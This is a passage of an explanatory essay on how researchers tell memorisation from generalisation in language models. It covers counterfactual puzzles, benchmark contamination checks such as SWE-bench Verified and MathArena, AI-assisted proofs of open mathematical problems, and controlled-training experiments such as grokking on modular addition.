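The model's success is labelled "robust" if its success rate drops by at most 0.10 on the worst of seven kinds of rewrite, and "spurious" if it drops by at least 0.25. The rewrites include new names, typing errors, distracting details and a version with no solution. "Spurious" is misleading, because a typing error may confuse a model that calculated the original answer correctly. Using the worst of seven results also makes a large drop more likely to occur by chance. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of success on every rewrite and gets ten attempts at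 each, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least one kind will show a drop of 0.25 or more.

### Letter strings and the problem of counting

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on letter puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 undergraduates.

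Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting memorised answers, since similar puzzles could be in its training data. They invented versions with a shuffled alphabet and with larger steps between letters. One shuffled alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t n j". In that order, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n". A model that used the normal alphabet would answer "b f z u". GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same weakness, and in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) they added comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues.

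Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new puzzles also test counting. To move two places forward from "t", a model has to work out that "t" is ninth and then find the eleventh letter, "j". Language models are bad at counting items in a list, so GPT-4 might identify the analogy and still give the wrong letter. That would explain why it did much better, and about as well as people, when it could run code to find the positions of letters.

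This is a good way to test whether a side skill caused the drop. If help with counting removes the drop, the drop was not evidence that the model failed to identify the analogy. However, GPT-4 could also reason at length before answering when it had code, whereas without code it had to give only its answer. This difference may account for some of the improvement. GPT-4 without code also did worse than people on puzzles that move one place, where difficulty with counting is a weaker explanation because the next letter is in the prompt.

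The critics were right that GPT-4's performance depended on familiar material, but they went too far in concluding from the drop that it could not make analogies. The alphabet was too new for GPT-4 to have memorised the answers, and the model solved the puzzles at a human level once it had help with a separate skill.

People also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In the reply by Webb and his colleagues, participants made significantly more errors when the puzzles involved moving two places instead of one, but we wouldn't conclude from this that they had memorised the easier answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can adapt to a new rule given enough time, even if they make mistakes at first. That is plausible, but they did not test people, and GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after 16 worked examples looks rather similar.

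A fairer test would give people and models both versions of a task and compare how much each group's score drops. If a model falls from 95 to 60 per cent and people fall from 90 to 80, the model has lost 25 points more than people have, and the difficulty people had with the new version doesn't explain that gap. The gap could still come from a side skill such as counting, so researchers also need to examine the wrong answers. An answer of "b f z u" or 89 suggests that the model kept to the familiar rule. Webb and his colleagues found that when GPT-4 could run code, 46 per cent of its errors followed another valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of the errors people made in Lewis and Mitchell's experiments.

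## Tasks that did not exist when the model was trained

A researcher can wait for a new question instead of altering an old one. If a contest publishes a problem in March 2026, its official solution cannot be in a corpus that ends in December 2025, so a model that solves the problem is not reciting that solution. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. A lower score on the new problems, like a lower score on altered ones, suggests that the model relied on recall for the old ones.

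### What makes the comparison fair

The old and new problems have to match in difficulty, format and popularity. A drop in score is weak evidence of recall if the later contests were harder, or if they asked for full proofs instead of a number. A famous problem may have worked solutions on dozens of websites, while an obscure one may have none. The same model can therefore seem to rely heavily on recall if the old problems are famous, and hardly at all if they are obscure.

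A second model with a later cutoff helps to separate difficulty from exposure. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Problems from 2024 | Problems from January to June 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a cutoff in December 2024 | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Model with a cutoff in June 2025 | 76% | 73% | 3 points |

The newer model could have seen all the problems, so its 3-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the 2025 problems are. The older model could have seen only the 2024 problems, and its score dropped 15 points. The additional 12 points are probably due to its exposure to the 2024 problems. This assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, and that solutions to the 2025 problems had time to spread across the web before the newer model's cutoff. Contestants' results, if published, can also show whether a contest became harder.

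Training cutoffs are less exact than they look. GPT-4's training data contained a small amount of material from after its September 2021 cutoff, so it may have included a few of the "new" problems. That would make the gap between its results on old and new problems look smaller than it should.

### Contest problems

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tried it on the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten of the problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date made no difference and ten successes fell at random among the twenty problems, the chance that all ten would be old problems is

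$$\frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{184{,}756}$$

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so GPT-4 very probably solved the earlier ones by reciting or adapting solutions in its training data.

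*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 did better on Codeforces problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only for problems published before its training cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier, the same link should have appeared for later problems.

Researchers now often test models as soon as a contest releases its problems. The best-known project that does this is MathArena, which Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues describe in *MathArena* (2025). They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 problems than this adjustment predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did nearly 60 points better.

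The smaller gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would typically score about 10 points differently on two years' sets by chance. Agreement among the models adds little, because they all faced the same problems, and the 2024 set may have suited language models better than it suited people. Neither chance nor the choice of problems can explain a gap of 60 points.

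A new problem may also have an old twin. The 2025 AIME opened by asking for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

so b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70. Soon after the contest, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found an almost identical question that was already on the website Quora. A model could have recalled the answer to this "new" problem from before its cutoff.

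The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder to pass by memorisation, because it asks for proofs and its organisers try to avoid known problems. When MathArena tested public models on the 2025 problems just after their release, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 of 42 points. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that summer. A year later an AI system got all 42 points for the first time, according to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يحقق العلامة الكاملة لأول مرة في أصعب مسابقة رياضيات عالمية* (2026). Both contests used new problems, so the improvement cannot come from memorised solutions to them, but it could come partly from training on more problems of a similar kind.

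### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Old questions become less useful with every new model, as the programming test SWE-bench Verified shows. It consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The original fixes and all later versions of the software are public, so any model with a recent training cutoff may have trained on them.

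In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two connected reasons, flawed tests and contamination.

At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

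OpenAI first noticed that a model could draw on memorised repairs when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, a name that a model could reproduce if it had memorised the original repair. In its working before the answer, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software being repaired, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

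OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, letting it vary its approach. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini wrote out a change to a rule for valid usernames, including the correct line numbers, when given little more than the task's number.

The Claude example is less convincing. Claude quoted word for word a comment and a few lines of code that the repair deleted. Those lines were in earlier public versions of the software, and a model taking the test would find them in the code it receives. Claude had memorised the program, but may not have memorised the repair. OpenAI also published only examples and did not estimate how many of the 500 tasks each model knew. The case against the test is still strong, because its faulty tasks reward knowledge that a model can get only by seeing the repair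 or guessing luckily.

Testers can stop a model from looking up a repair during the test. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI to its own runs of the test, describes cutting off network access and deleting the project's later history. These steps don't remove anything the model memorised in training. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But after a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too.

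### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

A question that appears unanswered may already have a published answer. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Bloom marked a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution.

In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, who had drawn the unicorn with GPT-4 and now worked at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had dealt with Problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, later wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. By leaving out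 "listed", Weil turned a claim about the problems' status on a website into a claim that nobody had solved them.

eWeek reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

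Some critics then exaggerated in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But the first post credited a 20-year-old solution, and Sellke's post accurately described how the website listed the problems. Most of the damage came from how people described the results.

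Bloom's reply changed what readers could conclude about GPT-5's ability from the same outputs. Ten new proofs would have shown that it could do research that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but the ten references showed only that it could recognise an old theorem as the answer to a question that Erdős had worded differently. This kind of search is useful, particularly where the literature is scattered and authors use different terms, and Bloom himself had missed these papers. But it gave little reason to expect that GPT-5 would solve an eleventh problem with no published answer.

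People checked later claims more carefully, though not always before announcing them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 on batches of problems. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and announced it as the first that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Nobody established whether GPT-5.2 had recalled that paper or rediscovered the result. In early January, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. They also had a program check the proof's logic, which can show that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

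A study that a Google DeepMind team led that month gives an idea of how often an "open" problem has a forgotten solution. The researchers ran Gemini on 700 conjectures with that label, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. So of the 13 problems they settled, 9 had already been solved, or 69 per cent. Suppose that a new AI solution to an obscure Erdős problem starts with this probability of having a forerunner. If a literature search would find a forerunner half the time and finds nothing, the probability falls only to

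$$\frac{0.69 \times 0.5}{0.69 \times 0.5 + 0.31} \approx 0.53$$

With a search that finds 95 per cent of forerunners, it falls to 0.10. The 69 per cent figure comes from a small sample and one system, but it explains why Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

### Proofs with no published solution

Famous problems are much less likely to have forgotten solutions, because so many experts would know of them. This makes the results of 2026 far better evidence of generalised reasoning than the Erdős list was a year earlier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Mathematicians had sought a proof of this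 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since the nineteenth century, so no model could have recalled one.

Mathematicians have traced in detail where the ideas behind one earlier result came from. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the proof and explain what was new in it.

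Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points separated by *a* units horizontally and *b* units vertically are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, counting every choice of order and sign. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances 1.

Multiplying by suitable primes gives more steps. The number 5 gives 8 steps, 5 × 13 = 65 gives 16, and 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But each doubling needs a larger prime than the last, and so a much larger grid. The gain per point therefore grows more and more slowly as the grid gets larger, which is why the grid fits Erdős's conjecture.

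Mathematicians can treat the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The same kind of construction works in other number systems, called number fields, that contain roots of more complicated equations. The degree of a field measures how complicated it is, and for the grid it is 2. OpenAI's model used a sequence of fields of increasing degree and kept the primes and the size of the region fixed. These primes each split into more factors as the degree rises, so the number of unit steps keeps multiplying without larger primes.

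If the degree is 2f, the number of points is at most Bᶠ, and the number of unit distances, counted once from each end, is at least Aᶠ. A and B stay the same as f grows, and A is larger than B. Therefore

$$\frac{\log(\text{unit distances})}{\log(\text{points})} \;\ge\; \frac{f \log A}{f \log B} = \frac{\log A}{\log B} > 1$$

If A were 120 and B were 100, for example, the exponent would be 1.04 at every degree, and Erdős's conjecture rules out any fixed exponent above 1. The actual exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points on a computer and counting.

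| Ingredient | What mathematicians had before |
|---|---|
| Replacing the grid with another number field | Some had tried this, without success |
| An argument that produces many numbers of size 1 | A closely related argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for another purpose |
| Endless sequences of fields that stay well behaved as the degree grows | A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich |
| Control over how chosen primes split in such a sequence | Stronger results by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
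| Point patterns from such sequences | Uses in error-correcting codes and in packing spheres in many dimensions |
| Letting the degree grow to place points in a plane | Nothing; this step was new |

The new step was not obvious. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that if we fix any one field and enlarge the region, as Erdős did with the grid, we get essentially Erdős's bound again. Trying a few fields would therefore suggest that the choice of field makes no difference. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

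Recall cannot explain this result. Mathematicians writing about the problem had repeatedly said that Erdős was probably right, so a model that repeated its corpus would have tried to prove the conjecture. Most of the model's written working was instead about building a counterexample. The model had learned the surrounding literature, and Victor Wang thinks the working shows that it used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's papers. But its argument about splitting primes was weaker and more complicated than theirs, which looks more like reworking an idea than copying it.

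### How far the new proofs are from the old ones

An open problem rules out recall of its solution but leaves open how much of the proof comes from published methods. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to think about this distance. Imagine the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

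$$2^k + t$$

The first term accounts for the fact that someone without the hints could try every possible list of that length. With 20 bits there are about a million lists, far too many for a person to try but perhaps not for a machine.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's hints begin with "look for a counterexample", go on to generalising Erdős's grid, and end with raising the degree while keeping the primes small. He thinks the list is fairly short, because most of the other ideas were already in the literature. On this view, the model's advantage was wide knowledge and patience with an approach that people thought hopeless. Melanie Matchett Wood similarly believes that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one. Tsimerman, who had tried and failed, warns that a finished proof always looks easier than it was.

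Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a machine reaching one by luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for later results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses OpenAI's release of October 2026, which contained results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples.

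These proofs recombine published methods too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that he recognised one of his own methods, from a paper with Sabine Braun, in two of the proofs. The method replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model applied it to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians, too, are said to reuse only a few tricks. Using a known trick where nobody had thought to use it is generalisation, just as carrying digits in addition is.

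A project called First Proof measures success on research problems more systematically. For its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not made public. The systems could not recall those solutions or find them on the web, yet the organisers knew that each problem had a proof of at most 12 pages. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven of ten problems right in June 2026. First Proof reports that in October, on ten new problems, the best system got nine right and GPT-6 Astra, without any added software, got seven. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two sets may differ in difficulty, but the best system in October did solve nine problems whose solutions were not public.

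First Proof also grades how well each solution credits earlier work, which gives some idea of how much the systems borrow. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that in June several systems used methods from papers on similar problems without citing them, and that some passages copied papers sentence by sentence. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought that the problems no system solved were not necessarily harder but were further from the published literature, as we would expect if the systems relied on similar published problems. But this is one person's impression of four problems, and every problem in the October set had at least one correct solution. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. A missing citation does not show that a model copied, since it may have reached a known idea by itself, but it makes any borrowed parts harder to find.

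Success on an open problem also shows only that a model can solve such problems, not how often it does. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the unit distance counterexample existence proofs. OpenAI's October release covers about 9 per cent of the problems that the model tried, and any prediction of how it will do on the next one needs to account for the other 91 per cent.

The proofs of 2026 don't show how GPT-4 drew a unicorn in 2022, because they come from different models with different training. GPT-4 failed on easy programming problems published a few days after its training data ended, but this doesn't settle whether it composed the unicorn, since a model may recall programs and still compose drawings. One could test its drawing by giving it a written description of a cartoon character that first appeared after its cutoff and asking for the character in TikZ. GPT-4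 could not have seen TikZ code for that character, but it could have seen code for many similar heads, legs and horns. A cutoff date can exclude a finished answer from the training data, but excluding similar examples requires control over what the data contains.

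## Experiments in which the researcher chooses the training data

A researcher who chooses the training data knows which cases the model has never seen, without having to search a corpus or trust a cutoff date. She withholds some cases, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the ones she withheld. But she usually has to train the model herself, so most of these experiments use small models and simple tasks.

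### Modular addition and grokking

In arithmetic modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on a random 30 per cent of the pairs. That left about 8,939 pairs for the test, according to *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which used the same split.

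A lookup table of the training pairs would get all of those right, but on the others it could only guess, with one chance in 113. Its accuracy on all pairs would be

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{1}{113} \approx 0.31$$

The network got nearly 100 per cent of the withheld pairs right, so it must have learned something more general than a table.

The network could still have adapted answers from similar training examples. Suppose it had learned that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, and that raising one of them by 1 raises the answer by 1. For 60 + 70, it could then start from 70 + 60 or from any of the eight pairs one step away from either sum. The chance that at least one of these nine pairs was in the training data is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 per cent. Even this would take some general learning, because the network receives the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols in no order. Nanda and colleagues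 could not tell from accuracy alone which rules the network had learned, so they examined its weights.

They found that the network treats addition as rotation. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency. It combines the angles of the two numbers and gives each possible answer c a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

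Here α is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the next-best answer, whose cosine is 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. When the researchers removed everything except these frequencies from the network's output, its error fell by 70 per cent. When they removed any one of the five, the error rose sharply.

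The network memorised the training pairs before it learned this method. Its accuracy on those pairs quickly reached 100 per cent while its accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed low. It got the withheld pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed move from memorising to generalising "grokking". Alethea Power and her colleagues first reported it in 2022.

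Although the improvement looks sudden, the rule forms gradually. Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the rotation method, while accuracy on the withheld pairs barely changed. Then the memorised answers faded and that accuracy jumped. The cause seems to be weight decay, a common training technique that pulls all the weights towards zero. The rotation method works with smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar technique never grokked, and networks with enough training data learned the rule without a delay. Weight decay removed the stored answers in this network, but a language model can keep a stored answer after it has learned the rule, as in the earlier example of 2¹⁰⁰.

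*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later findings that networks with other training settings learn to do the same sums by other methods. The method networks use for multiplication modulo a prime number looked much messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had analysed it with the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, and finding it only requires adding the exponents 2 and 3. So if researchers look inside a network and find no rule, it may still have one.

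### Memorising logic puzzles and learning to solve them

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on full language models, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". Whether Ann's remark is true or false, one of them must be a knight and the other a knave. Bob's remark is therefore false, so he is the knave and Ann is the knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", his remark is true and the answer is reversed. A model that repeated a memorised answer to the original puzzle would get the altered one wrong.

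The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini further on puzzles with two to eight people, using 1,000 puzzles for most sizes. A program then altered the puzzles so that their answers changed. The memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after the change:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{puzzles solved in both forms}}{\text{puzzles solved in the original form}}\right)$$

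On training puzzles with eight people, the score was about 0.5, so the models had clearly memorised many answers. But they also got better at reasoning while they did so. As Llama's training continued, its memorisation score rose, yet the share of its solved puzzles that failed after a change fell. These invented numbers show how both can happen:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
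| Training puzzles solved, out of 100 | 40 | 95 |
| Solved only in the original form | 30 | 57 |
| Solved in both forms | 10 | 38 |
| Memorisation score | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Share of solved puzzles that fail after a change | 75% | 60% |

Performance on new puzzles is clearer evidence of reasoning. Models trained on puzzles with one number of people generally improved on puzzles with other numbers too. After GPT-4o-mini had trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, it solved 52 per cent of new ones, up from almost none. A guess would be right once in 256 times, and there are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so neither guessing nor stored answers can explain this result.

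Llama improved even when every answer in its training data was wrong. A wrong answer misidentified at least one person but often got the others right, which makes the improvement less surprising. GPT-4o-mini improved when at most half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

The memorisation score probably overstates memorisation. A model that reasons unreliably will sometimes solve one version of a puzzle and fail the other, even if it has seen neither. A better measure is how much higher the score is on training puzzles than on new ones, and Xie and colleagues generally found higher scores on training puzzles. The score also rose to about 0.8 when they redefined knights as liars. A model that kept the usual meaning of "knight" would fail this test even if it worked out every answer by reasoning.

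Xie and colleagues also controlled only the last part of the training. Puzzles about knights and knaves have been popular since the 1970s, so the earlier training data of both models probably included some.

### Comparing facts and chaining them

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing a world of facts and training a transformer on nothing else. In one experiment, the network had to chain two facts. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it had to conclude that Barack's wife was born in 1964. It had to answer without writing out any steps.

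The invented world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. The training data included every fact. For 95 per cent of the facts, it also included many of the conclusions that follow from chaining two of them, about 274,000 in total. The other 5 per cent appeared only on their own. The researchers could therefore test the network on new chains of facts that had appeared in other chains during training, and on chains of facts that had not appeared in any.

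After 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised its training data but got at most 9.2 per cent of the new chains of familiar facts right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. On chains of the other facts, it still scored zero after 2 million steps.

In another experiment, the network had to compare two facts, such as two people's ages. It again generalised only after long training, but this time it also correctly compared facts that had not appeared in any training comparison.

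| Test | Chaining two facts | Comparing two facts |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of facts seen in other combinations | Succeeded after long training | Succeeded after long training |
| Combinations of facts seen only on their own | Failed | Succeeded after long training |

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by where the network stores its facts. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers. To chain facts, this one looked up Michelle in its lower layers and her year of birth in its upper layers, so it needed a copy of the second fact in the upper layers. Training did not lead it to store one there if the fact had never been the second step of a chain. To compare two ages, it could look up both in the lower layers, where it stored all its facts. When the researchers made layers share their weights, the network did better at chaining unfamiliar facts.

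They explain the delay with an idea from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), that a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete inside the network. A network that memorises everything has to store 38,000 single facts and 274,000 conclusions, while one that works out the conclusions needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 76,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and that solution's advantage grows with the number of conclusions per fact. With 18 conclusions per fact instead of 7.2, the network reached 96.7 per cent on new chains before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities without changing this ratio had no such effect.

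The result is a precise example of a model that generalises in one way but not in another. It does not show that transformers cannot chain facts, because a chatbot that first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle" feeds the name back into its lowest layer and can look up the year there. Long training does not guarantee success. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that networks that had grokked did not always use a general mechanism and could fail to apply one to new facts.

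### Written working on unseen combinations

Writing out the steps does not help a model that has learned them only in certain combinations. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models had to write out the step in between.

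The models solved every problem that used a combination from their training data. In one test, they trained on three of the four combinations and were tested on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns APPLE into PPLEA and then PLEAP. They wrote the correct working but gave the right answer only 0.01 per cent of the time. In another test, they trained on the two different operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every answer right even though all their working was wrong. This can happen because both orders give the same result, CCYRN for APPLE, so a model could repeat the familiar steps and still get the right answer.

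This is good evidence that correct working and a correct answer do not always occur together. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that reasoning of this kind is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. Training on two operations and four combinations does very little to push a model towards learning a general way of combining steps. The models also quickly learned the unseen combination when it made up only 0.015 per cent of the data in further training.

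Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta$$

R is the average error, B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the two sets of data differ, from 0 to 1. If the test contains only cases missing from the training data, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore neither rules out nor implies failure on new cases. The modular addition network succeeded even though its training and test pairs did not overlap.

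### Swings during pre-training

In large models, the change from memorising to generalising may also be more complicated than a single shift. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo 3 from different points in its pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. One prompt contained 32 solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved one such as 68 − 60. A model that continued the pattern would answer 33, and one that did the subtraction would answer 8.

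After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-parameter model got 81 per cent of these questions right. After 2.19 trillion it got none right, and after 2.21 trillion it was back at 81.7 per cent. Meanwhile, its scores on ordinary tests hardly moved. Wen and colleagues found similar swings when they reversed the labels in a set of film reviews, so that good reviews in the prompt were labelled negative. The model sometimes followed the reversed labels and sometimes went back to their usual meaning.

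A single further training step changed almost nothing, so the swings are not just noise from the last few steps. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. To test this, they continued training one copy on data chosen to favour either the pattern or the calculation. Its behaviour settled in the intended direction, but it kept swinging when the data was random.

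A single failure therefore may not show that a model lacks an ability. If a model subtracts correctly before and after a period of wrong answers, it probably had not forgotten how to subtract. More likely, another mechanism determined its answers. The point at which a company stops training can also affect how well a model generalises later. Wen and colleagues gave two saved copies of a model the same additional training in mathematics. On a difficult science exam, the copy that had done better on their tests scored 36.3 per cent, while the other, which had been trained on more text, scored 29.8 per cent.

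### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also control a realistic corpus by using only text from before a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events does not work reliably. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) therefore trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

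One experiment tested whether models trained on old text could write Python, a language that appeared some sixty years after their training data ends. The prompts contained a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example in the prompt. For the best of these programs, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

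This is certainly not recall. Levine and colleagues think it suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but adaptation describes it better, since the source was in the prompt and only one character changed. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that made this change by chance in 2 per cent of attempts would have an 87 per cent probability of making it at least once in 100.

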